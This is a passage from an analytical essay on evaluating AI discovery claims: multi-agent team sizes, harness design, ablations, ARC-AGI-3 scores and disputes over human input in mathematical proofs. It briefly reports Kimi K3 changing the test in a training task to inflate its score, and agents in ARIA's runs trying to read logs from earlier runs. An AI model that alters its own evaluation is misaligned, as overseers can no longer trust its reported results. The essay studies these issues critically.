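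| Agents per problem | 10% on every problem | 50% on 20 problems, 0% on 80 | 49.6% on 20 problems, 0.1% on 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 65 | 20 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

Putting the average of 10% into the formula gives the first system's results. For the second system, the prediction is far too high, because ten agents solve nearly as many problems as 10,000 do. Whenever *p* varies between problems, using its average in the formula overestimates how many problems several agents will solve, because extra tries on easy problems add few new solutions.

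The third system shows why very large teams should not be dismissed. Its agents almost never solve the 80 hard problems, but 10,000 tries at each are enough. A small test could not distinguish it from the second system, because one try at each hard problem would produce only 0.08 successes on average. A company that succeeds with 10,000 agents may therefore have shown something that a test of one agent would miss, though thousands of tries fail for each problem solved.

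Agents can also fail together for reasons other than the model. If the prompt misstates the problem, every agent inherits the mistake. If agents exchange messages, one agent's error can mislead the others. There is also some evidence that agents tend to make similar decisions more generally. ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, summarising Anthropic's August study, lists homogeneous decision-making among the problems found.

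But copies of one model can make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes one agent that approved a false lemma (a statement used to prove a larger theorem) after arguing that one case was fine, and another that calculated that case and found a counterexample. Using different models may further reduce shared mistakes. Station mixes models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but its main experiment doesn't separate the effect of the mixture from that of the other design choices.

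### Many agents against one

To test whether extra agents are worth having, researchers need to give one agent the same resources as the team. Kim and colleagues came close to this in 260 experiments with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, although one model was no longer available for two of the sets. They kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the maximum total number of steps, so a lone agent could take more steps than each member of a team.

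The effect ranged from a large gain to a large loss. For five of the sets, the table compares the average scores of the best and worst of the four team arrangements with that of a single agent.

| Task set | Kind of work | Best arrangement | Worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across web pages | +9% | −35% |
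| WorkBench | Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In the finance tasks, a single agent worked through news and company filings one after another and covered too little. A coordinator could send workers to different sources at the same time, which raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Only the third was necessary, and the others used up steps that the task needed.

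Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower the score once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. I would be cautious about applying that threshold elsewhere.

The finance tasks had a low starting score and were easy to divide, while the Minecraft tasks had a higher starting score and were not, so six task sets aren't enough to fully separate the two explanations. The models also date from 2025.

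Agents that didn't communicate with each other did especially badly in Minecraft, but the system joined their outputs together and had no checker to select a correct one. The experiment therefore doesn't test the at-least-one-success formula, and a team with Lean as its checker could do much better. The budgets were also equal only in the maximum number of steps, and a step can use few tokens or many. By the paper's measure, teams had a computational overhead of 58% to 515% over a single agent. If that extra computation was mostly tokens, a comparison at equal tokens would favour the single agent more.

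Later studies add evidence about token use and how agents are arranged, but they don't settle the comparison at equal tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, while total tokens kept increasing. These figures measure only token use, and a team that uses more tokens might still produce better software.

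Du and Chung gave Station the research questions from three machine-learning papers, withheld the findings and measured what share of them the agents rediscovered. Station, whose agents work as peers, recovered 62.7% on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system in which one agent delegates to sub-agents, recovered 15.4%. The researchers matched the time spent on experiments, but Station also had a mixture of models, a supervising agent and regular prompts to reconsider its direction. On one task, removing the supervisor and those prompts lowered Station's score from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above Codex's 6.1%. Those two features explain only part of the gap, and the rest could come from the peer arrangement, the mixture of models or something else. Because both systems used several agents, the comparison also can't show whether one agent would have done as well.

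Cursor, which makes a programming tool, compared an old and a new design for its teams of agents. Both had to build the database program SQLite from its documentation, with the same models and time limit. With one model, the new design passed 80% of the hidden tests in four hours, while the old one went so badly that Cursor paused it before the second hour. The same model can therefore succeed or fail depending on how a system organises its agents.

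### Dozens of agents on two enormous proofs

Formalization suits a team because people or agents can break a theorem into smaller statements and Lean can check each proof separately. Two of the largest formalizations of 2026 each used "dozens" of agents.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean version in 11 days. Anthropic reports that in several early attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that gives every agent the same map of the proof. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, describes a single tree in which Lean proofs link the statements. Agents could use it to find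 unproved statements to work on.

According to Claude's own later assessment, which Anthropic published, around 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of statements in other files. Some of this may be copying that took little work, but it means that neither the number of agents nor the number of theorems measures distinct contributions.

Anthropic says the human direction consisted of occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. People wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal.

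The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days. This could mean a few dozen agents in total or several swarms of that size. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 human contributors and includes the initial blueprint given to the agents, but a list of names doesn't show how many hours each person worked. The opening summary of Axiom's announcement gives the number of days, agents and lines of code, but no token total.

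In November, Anthropic repeated the Fermat formalization with a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers, which worked without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them.

| | Fermat, August | Fermat, repeated | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | "Swarms of dozens" |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
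| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion | Not in the opening summary |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Human direction | Occasional instructions from one researcher | Initial prompt and materials, automatic reminders | Direction by engineers and mathematicians |

Readers can't rank Anthropic's and Axiom's systems by their agent counts. "Dozens" covers a wide range, the theorems differ, and the agents started with different materials and received different amounts of direction. Output per day is no better a measure, because more lines can mean a less concise proof. Axiom's agents wrote about 1.8 million lines a day and Anthropic's about 1.2 million, but Anthropic's second team proved Fermat's theorem in one-seventh of the original length.

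The repeated Fermat run does not isolate the effect of adding agents. It finished the same theorem about nine times faster, but it used a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The agents also received 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Any of these could account for part of the improvement. The introduction to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the model formalized the proof "in 30 hours" but does not mention the lemmas.

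Each agent in the larger team wrote about 2 million tokens on average, compared with at least 60 million in the first run if "dozens" means fewer than 100. The average rate was about 19 tokens a second, which may reflect time spent waiting for Lean to check code or for the lead to assign work. Computing resources can also limit a team. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

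### What to publish with the count

To make an agent count useful, the announcer should give the peak and total for each run and state whether they include sub-agents. The announcer should also describe how the agents were organized and what they could share. Martin does much of this for the repeated Fermat run, explaining that the helpers took work from the lead, claimed tasks and exchanged notes through a shared database, and submitted proofs to a common store of code.

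Readers also need the result of a single agent with the same budget, since without it they can't tell what the team added. For the largest runs this test is impractical. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 230 days to write the 2 billion tokens of the repeated Fermat run, and about 41 years to write the 130 billion that OpenAI reported for Navier–Stokes. Speed is also the clearest benefit of a large team, which can finish in days even if one agent would have needed fewer tokens.

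A company could run the comparison on smaller problems instead. Axiom has published the time and tokens that its multi-agent system, AxiomProver, used on problems from the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One solution took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens. If those are output tokens, a single agent writing 100 a second could produce the same number in under 20 hours. Repeating the test on all 12 problems would show how often the single agent matched AxiomProver.

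## The harness: tools, prompts, scoring and stopping rules

A comparison between one agent and a team is informative only if both use the same prompts, tools and memory. These are part of the harness, which also determines what feedback the model gets, when it tries again and which answer it keeps. Changing the harness can therefore change the result even if the model stays the same.

### A generic discovery loop

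Many discovery harnesses repeat one basic loop. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the harness picks an earlier candidate, prompts the model for several variations on it, scores them and adds them to the history from which it picks again. The pseudocode below adds the steps around that loop. "H" marks where people usually put in knowledge of the particular task, and "(H)" marks general settings that they may have adjusted to suit it.

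```
problem = statement + hints                               # H
start   = first candidate                                 # H
score   = program or procedure that grades a candidate    # H
tools   = what the model may use or look up               # (H)

for each run, up to R runs:                               # (H)
    history = [start and its score]
    until the budget runs out or progress stalls:         # (H)
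        parents  = choose(history)                        # (H)
        context  = problem + parents + summary(history)   # (H)
        children = N new candidates from model(context, tools)
        for each child:
            add child and score(child) to history
    add the best candidate in history to finalists

return select(finalists)                                  # (H)
```

In the simplest harness that Gupta and colleagues tested, `choose` always returns the highest-scoring candidate so far. With their smaller models, each run had 100 rounds of 16 variations, or 1,600 candidates.

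Only the step that produces new candidates has to use a language model. Ordinary software or a person can do the other steps, though newer harnesses use the model for more of them.

People supply much of the knowledge before the model writes anything. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) test a research system from the company Sakana AI on five machine-learning tasks. For each task, researchers prepared a working program for the system to improve and another program to score the improvements. A starting program may already contain the approach that leads to the answer, and a scoring program encodes somebody's judgement of what counts as progress.

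### What the model receives

A prompt may contain much more than the problem itself. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes prompts, for example, came to include the Euler solution and insights from other groups. A reader who thought the agents started with only the Clay Mathematics Institute's official text would overestimate how far they got.

The exact wording of the prompt also affects how to interpret a score. Lange and colleagues asked agents to improve a program that trains a small mathematics model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions so strictly that it never adjusted numerical settings after changing the algorithm, which held back its score. In two of its three runs, Kimi K3 changed how the program tested the trained model, which inflated the score. The researchers had asked for better training but hadn't specified in the prompt that the test must stay the same. They found the changes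 to the test only when they audited the programs by hand.

Tools and internet access affect whether a result counts as a discovery. In the same experiments, the agents' best programs combined several recent techniques for training language models. Lange and colleagues don't call the techniques independent rediscoveries, because the agents could search the web and the techniques were probably in the models' training data.

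Internet access can also differ between tasks in one paper. AgentDiscover is a harness from Texas A&M University that leaves most search decisions to the model. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, tested it on 24 problems and allowed web search on only two. On one of those, a mathematical inequality, the system improved the best published bound to 1.50274. The main rival harness, which reached 1.50282, also had web search, so the comparison is fair. But readers need to know that the model could search the web to judge whether it found the construction without help.

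Agents may also find information that nobody meant to give them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder, built an AI scientist called Albert and placed it in simulated worlds with invented laws of nature. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, report that in early runs some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts. The researchers don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but it meant that the runs were no longer independent. If a second run can read the first run's logs, it may copy the discovery instead of making it again. A list of approved tools would not reveal this, so those announcing a discovery also have to say how the harness separated the runs and, ideally, which files the agents opened.

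Memory determines what the model can build on. A long search produces more text than a model can read at once, so the harness must discard old text, summarise it or store it where the model can look it up. AgentDiscover stores every idea and candidate in a database, and when an agent stalls, a new one starts with the database but not the old conversation. Farahbakhsh and colleagues replayed eight sessions with the history in plain files instead. Before submitting their first candidate, the agents with files made 1.4 times as many calls to the model and read 1.3 times as many tokens as those with the database.

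Memory can also persist from one run to the next. In one of ARIA's tests, Albert could pass general advice about strategy to later runs, but a filter removed exact values. If a paper doesn't disclose what carried over, readers may credit a system with solving a problem in two hours when it started with lessons from several weeks of earlier work.

### How the search proceeds

The rule for choosing earlier candidates may always pick the best, sometimes pick one at random, or keep several separate populations and occasionally mix them. In AgentDiscover, the model chooses. If the announcer doesn't disclose how candidates were chosen, readers can't tell whether the model planned the search or only supplied variations for an algorithm that people designed.

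The feedback can be a single number, a pass or fail, or a detailed error message. A score that gives partial credit helps the model move toward a better solution, but designing one requires knowledge of the problem. The score used during the search may also be higher than the result on fresh data. Lange and colleagues checked for this with a separate test set. During the search, the best score in the training task rose from 52.7% to 71.9%. On the separate test, the best program scored 68.0% and the original 47.8%, so the improvement was real. However, one configuration used such aggressive settings that training sometimes failed when the researchers repeated it.

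Retry rules can change which system looks best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search strategies using the same model and scoring program, giving each strategy 40 runs of 200 rounds. On one task, planning cheap data transfers between cloud computers, AdaEvolve had the highest expected score from a single run at 1.50 thousandths, followed by OpenEvolve at 1.33 and EvoX at 1.19. When only the best of 40 runs counted, EvoX came first at 1.82, ahead of AdaEvolve at 1.59 and OpenEvolve at 1.52. A paper reporting a single run could therefore correctly recommend a different strategy from a paper reporting the best of 40.

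A stopping rule is easiest to interpret when researchers fix it in advance. The harness in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) stops when it reaches a spending limit or a maximum number of rounds, then returns the best candidate. If people instead stop when they see something impressive, the cost of that run is a poor estimate of what the next success will cost.

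Some harnesses abandon weak runs early. Gupta and colleagues found that scores a tenth of the way through a run predicted the final ranking poorly, with correlations between 0 and 0.47. By the halfway point, the correlation exceeded 0.7 for 11 of the 12 model-problem combinations they studied. A team that abandons runs after the first tenth will probably discard some that would have finished well. If it then reports only the completed runs, its success rate will look too high.

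A retry rule can also replace human prompting. An Anthropic employee had to tell Claude to keep going on the Riemann hypothesis, but in the repeated Fermat run the harness sent reminders automatically. An announcement that nobody intervened during a run may mean only that people wrote the interventions into the harness beforehand.

The last step where a person may contribute is choosing the final answer. If software returns the highest scorer, the system has chosen its own answer, but a specialist who picks one promising explanation from 50 has supplied part of the judgement needed to recognise a discovery. An automatic rule also needs explaining, because it can raise the reported success rate. ARIA ran each model three times in each simulated world and reported the best run. A model that finds all the laws in 30% of runs would do so at least once in three independent runs 66% of the time.

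### Same model, different harness

In the largest of these experiments, Gupta and colleagues found that no harness was clearly best. They tested 30 harnesses on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. They ran each harness five times for each combination of model and problem, and compared the best run with the best of five runs of the simple harness that always revises its highest-scoring output, with the same number of outputs per run.

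The most successful alternative revised the best candidate 80% of the time and a randomly chosen earlier one 20% of the time. It beat the simple harness on most of the 12 combinations in 91% of resampled comparisons. But, as with the blood markers, the best of 30 alternatives is likely to look good by chance. The *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the alternative were no better than the simple harness, was 0.023 before the researchers corrected for this and 0.678 afterwards. The full version of OpenEvolve, a widely used and much more complicated harness, beat the simple one on most combinations in only 3% of comparisons.

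These results don't prove that all harnesses are equally good. Five runs may be too few to detect a moderate improvement, and the models were small by current standards, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. A harness that started 12 runs with different search rules and gradually dropped the weakest did raise the average score from 84.35% to 85.75%.

AgentDiscover shows larger differences between harnesses with a stronger model. One task was to speed up a program on a simulated processor, where fewer cycles are better. All the harnesses used Claude Opus 5 at low reasoning effort and the same scoring program.

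| Harness | Cycles after spending $25 on the model | After $50 | After $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |

At $100, AgentDiscover's program needed 12.6% fewer cycles than the best rival's. Each figure comes from a single run, but when Farahbakhsh and colleagues repeated runs on nine tasks, AgentDiscover had the best average on all of them. The harness made no visible difference on some other problems. For example, all five harnesses scored 26.26 on PRISM, a scheduling task.

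Farahbakhsh and colleagues think AgentDiscover does better than fixed search algorithms because the model directs the search and can see all of it. The table only partly supports this. CORAL also lets agents direct the search, but at all three budgets it did worse than EvoX, which doesn't. Letting agents direct the search is therefore not enough, and AgentDiscover's memory and fresh starts may account for much of its lead.

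The unit of the budget also matters. On 11 tasks, including PRISM, the researchers limited each harness to 100 submitted candidates instead of a sum of money. AgentDiscover's agents can run their own experiments before submitting, so their 100 submissions may involve much more testing than 100 candidates in a harness that scores every one. The comparison at equal spending avoids this problem.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues also separately tested a second agent that reads past sessions and writes advice. They copied partly completed runs and gave the advice to only one copy. With the advice, the next agent beat the previous best score within two candidates in 73% of 15 comparisons, against 33% without it. But Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the advice for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so the gain could come from having an adviser or from using a stronger model. Testing an adviser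 that runs on Haiku would help separate the two.

ARIA found that the same addition to the harness can help one model and not another. In its alloy test, Albert had to choose the proportions of 40 ingredients to make the best material. Each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. The researchers tried four models with and without the ability to write code, and with and without memory of earlier strategies, running each configuration 50 times. They also built an optimiser by hand for comparison.

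Rowstron and Chadha found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from the extra harness features. When it could write code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, and many of its programs were too large for the time and memory available. GPT-5.4 wrote smaller programs and used about 35 experiments per run, or 22.5 when it also had memory. A reader who knew only that a system "could write code" would not know whether that had helped.

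### Same harness, different model

The opposite experiment changes the model and keeps the harness the same. In ARIA's simulated worlds, every model used the same version of Albert, a harness in which separate agents propose hypotheses, choose one and carry out the experiment. Each world had about five hidden laws, and a run could last up to 24 hours.

In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three laws in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. Both models used the same harness, so the difference in chemistry probably comes from the models, though with three runs each, chance could also contribute. The scoring did not penalize false laws, so a model could guess freely without lowering its score.

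Lange and colleagues ran 70 research campaigns, testing 14 combinations of model and programming harness on each of the five tasks. The harnesses were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Pi and OpenCode. The last two work with several companies' models. Each campaign had 20 rounds of investigation and ended with a paper, which an AI reviewer scored from 1 to 10.

The choice of model affected the scores more than the choice of harness did. No harness was best with every model. OpenCode came last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Companies' own harnesses gave their models no consistent advantage.

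This is limited evidence against the importance of harnesses. All 70 campaigns ran inside Sakana's larger system, which supplied the task, shared memory and checks, and only the programming harness inside it changed. Each combination had one campaign per task, so the results don't show how much scores vary by chance. The reviewer's scores also correlated only moderately (0.44) with the resulting programs' performance.

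### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test outside scientific discovery, gives a clearer measurement of how much a harness can matter. It consists of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in its *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the model reached that score with a special setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

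ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses and gives detailed results for the previous version. The harnesses differ in how they handle memory. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and it needs no hints about the games. The table gives the score and the total cost of the test at four levels of reasoning effort.

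| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The adapter was cheaper at every level, so a larger budget does not explain its higher scores. ARC Prize also tried a third harness that let the model run code. The model wrote its own planners and search programs, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

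OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens, when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed old text instead of deleting it. OpenAI published the score with both changes but not with each alone, so readers can't tell which contributed more.

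ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness to use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI recommends tests that match how people use its products. I think both are right, because the two approaches serve different purposes. Someone choosing a system for research wants to know what it can do with its best available harness, while someone comparing models needs equal conditions. ARC Prize now reports both results, with labels.

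Comparing a standard-harness score with an adapter score can exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on the standard harness in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 with the adapter in September, an increase of about 92 percentage points. On the standard harness alone, the increase was about 55 points, to 62.7%.

### Why dividing the credit requires ablations

An ablation removes or replaces one component of a system and repeats the test. Without an ablation, a successful run shows only that a particular model and harness worked together. An older model might have succeeded with the same harness, or the new model with a much simpler one.

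Even ablations may not give a single number for how much each component contributed, because the number can depend on the order in which components are added. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with neither reasoning nor the adapter, and 98.6% with the adapter and maximum reasoning effort. Adding maximum reasoning first raises the score by 27.5 points, and the adapter then adds 35.9. Adding the adapter first raises the score by 61.5 points, and reasoning then adds only 1.9.

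The same can happen with a model and a harness, especially if a company designed them for each other. OpenAI trains its models to use reasoning from earlier in a conversation, so a harness that deletes this reasoning may lower their scores more than the scores of a model that wasn't trained to use it.

The minimum useful experiment tests the new model and an older one, each in both the new harness and a simple one. Changing the model and harness together makes it impossible to separate their effects. Lange and colleagues changed both in part of their training experiment, which compared Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Kimi K3 in Pi. Kimi scored about as well as Claude at a quarter of the cost. Lange and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can matter a lot, but this comparison can't show whether the saving came from Kimi or from Pi.

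Testing each part also requires several runs. When Lange and colleagues removed two agents' shared memory, the search slowed, but with three runs per version they found no statistically significant difference in final scores. As with comparisons of team size, these tests can use smaller problems when a discovery is too expensive to repeat.

### Disclosing a harness without releasing its code

We mostly have to infer why companies keep a discovery harness private. The most obvious reason is commercial. OpenAI notes that commercial developers tune harnesses to each model's features and quirks, and in its own experiment two settings tripled a score. A competitor who could read a company's harness might get similar gains without paying for the experiments that found them. Full transcripts could also expose reasoning that a provider normally hides.

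Another reason to withhold details is to protect a test. ARIA leaves out the details of its simulated worlds so that they don't enter future models' training data. It still describes Albert's agents, memory, time limit and scoring in ordinary language, which is enough for a reader to spot the best-of-three rule and the missing penalty for false laws.

A company could do the same for a discovery. The table gives an example for an imaginary mathematical result.

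| Part of the harness | Example of a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Problem and prompts | The published conjecture and two hints from a specialist, quoted in full |
| Tools and internet | Python and a copy of the web from 1 June; no access to files from other runs |
| Memory | Summaries within each run; nothing carried over between runs |
| New candidates | The model chose which earlier attempts to revise |
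| Feedback | Error messages from Lean; no partial credit |
| Retries and stopping | 20 runs, each with a limit of 50 million output tokens; no manual restarts |
| Final selection | The first complete proof that Lean accepted |

If prompts contain trade secrets, the company could publish the hints about the problem and leave out the general instructions. It should date any changes it made during the run. It could also report how often the same model solves the problem in a public harness with the same budget. Outsiders would then have a baseline they could check once the model is available.

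## What people and earlier work supplied

Outside knowledge may reach a discovery system through a specialist's hints in the harness. People also choose the problem, step in during the run and decide which output to publish. The model may have learned a key idea in training or may read one in a paper while it works. The table gives an example of each route and the record that would let an outsider check it.

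| Route | Example | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | A company picks a problem after hearing that somebody has solved it | Dated reasons for the choice |
| Hint about the answer | The prompt asks for a disproof instead of leaving the question open | Every initial prompt |
| Steering during the run | A researcher tells the model to go back to a promising strategy | Every later message from a person |
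| Papers read during the run | An agent finds the main argument online | Every page the agents opened |
| Training data | The model reuses an argument from a paper it saw in training | Date the training data ends, and a search of that data |
| User data | A customer's unpublished drafts help to train the next model | The customer's account settings, and a search of the training data |
| Selection and repair | Specialists pick the best of several proofs and ask for a gap to be filled | All outputs, before any editing |

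People who announce a result often call the system autonomous without describing these routes. The word can mean that nobody typed anything after the first prompt, or only that people left the technical work to the model. Quanta Magazine describes the Navier–Stokes proof as the work of "10,000 autonomous AI agents under their direction", where "their" refers to OpenAI's mathematicians. Both parts of that description are accurate, because the agents chose their own steps and people directed the search.

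*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for claims about what AI can do in mathematics, in which the tools succeed at some expense, at some success rate and "with some level of human supervision". A claim that doesn't specify that level could describe anything from a single prompt to a year of collaboration.

Even a short hint can greatly reduce the number of runs a model needs to get a result. Suppose a model finds a certain proof in one run out of 10,000 when it gets only the problem, and in one run out of ten when the prompt also names the right method. A company that gave only the problem and a company that also named the method could both truthfully report that nobody intervened during the successful run, but the first would need, on average, a thousand times as many runs.

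### OpenAI's First Proof attempt

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a test of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already solved the questions but kept the proofs unpublished and encrypted while others worked on the problems for a week, so no system could look up the answers.

OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model that was still in training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model first solved problems 9 and 10 and, in the company's estimation, at least three more as training continued. The answers therefore came from several versions of the model. OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February. It thought its answer to problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. That left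 five answers it thought had a high chance of being correct.

OpenAI describes its supervision as limited and lists what its staff did. Staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts.

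The news site The Sociable reports that the challenge's rules required all mathematical ideas to come from the AI and ruled out human input on the mathematics. But the organisers write in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that they neither enforced rules nor graded answers in the first round.

Formatting help was clearly harmless under the reported rule. The suggestions to retry a strategy are harder to classify. They added no new idea if the strategy came from the model, but they did pass on a person's judgement about which idea was worth pursuing, which is a large part of research. Expert feedback is also ambiguous. OpenAI says its requests for clarification were meant to make the reasoning easier to verify, but asking a model to explain an unclear step may also lead it to replace a step that was wrong.

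A log of the messages would help settle these questions. OpenAI instead added an appendix with prompt patterns and examples that "aim to simulate" its manual interactions with the models. The appendix shows what kind of help the staff gave, but not how often or which proofs depended on it. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like", and readers know about the retries and the human selection only because the company disclosed them.

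Other participants also found they had to stay involved. *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, by Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, reported AI solutions, still under audit, to two of the problems. Its first lesson is that "one prompt isn't enough".

As Nature reported, nobody could independently confirm that the first round's systems had worked without human help, so in the second round the test's organisers ran the systems themselves and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a third round, released in October 2026, in which five systems each had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without interactive help from people. GPT-6 Astra passed seven problems, and a system called ProofCouncil passed nine.

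The problems, the model and the grading had all changed since February, so Astra's seven passes don't show that OpenAI's help that month made no difference. The later rounds rule out steering and human selection during the test, though the people who built each harness could still put general advice about proofs into its prompts.

### The dispute over the fluid equations

Unpublished test questions don't help when a company announces a solution to a famous problem that other people are already working on, as happened with Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced related results, found with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, on the night of 7 September 2026, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

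They had proved that a fluid obeying the viscosity-free Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth outside force, and they had similar results for two other fluid models. They had not solved the Millennium problem but, according to Quanta, said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

The pair used AI heavily, including OpenAI's products. One of the three results, on fluid in a porous material, appears in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026). The paper says that Claude and Codex wrote its main body and handled delicate bookkeeping, while the mathematicians supplied the ideas for adapting an earlier construction. The models seem to have done more on the Euler result. Quanta quotes Buckmaster as calling the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent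 him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress in the preceding week and then adopted the method they were using. He also said the pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, but he did not claim to know whether OpenAI had used them.

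OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and says it later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. Its own Euler result is for a fluid with no outside force. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, also said that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web, according to the news site TNW in *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

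The two sides' methods give only weak evidence of a leak. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the company's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. But both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had proved that a version of the Euler equations can develop singularities under a less well-behaved force. Agents with a stored copy of the internet could have found that work without seeing anyone's drafts. OpenAI also says it covered every version of the problem, so it would have tried this route even without a tip.

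The rumour was still useful information, because it suggested that problems of this difficulty were now within reach. OpenAI says it heard only that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. The exact wording matters because a company that already knew which problem to attack, and that the answer was a breakdown, could have avoided much of the work on other problems, which used about 170 billion of the 300 billion output tokens in OpenAI's effort.

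The two sides also disagree about how much people contributed to OpenAI's proof. Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had produced it "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. Bubeck has since said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. Both accounts could be true if Bubeck was counting only mathematical ideas and Buckmaster was counting every decision that directed the search.

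According to Bubeck, the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on their own Euler proof. If so, the proof is not evidence of what a mathematician can do with publicly available AI.

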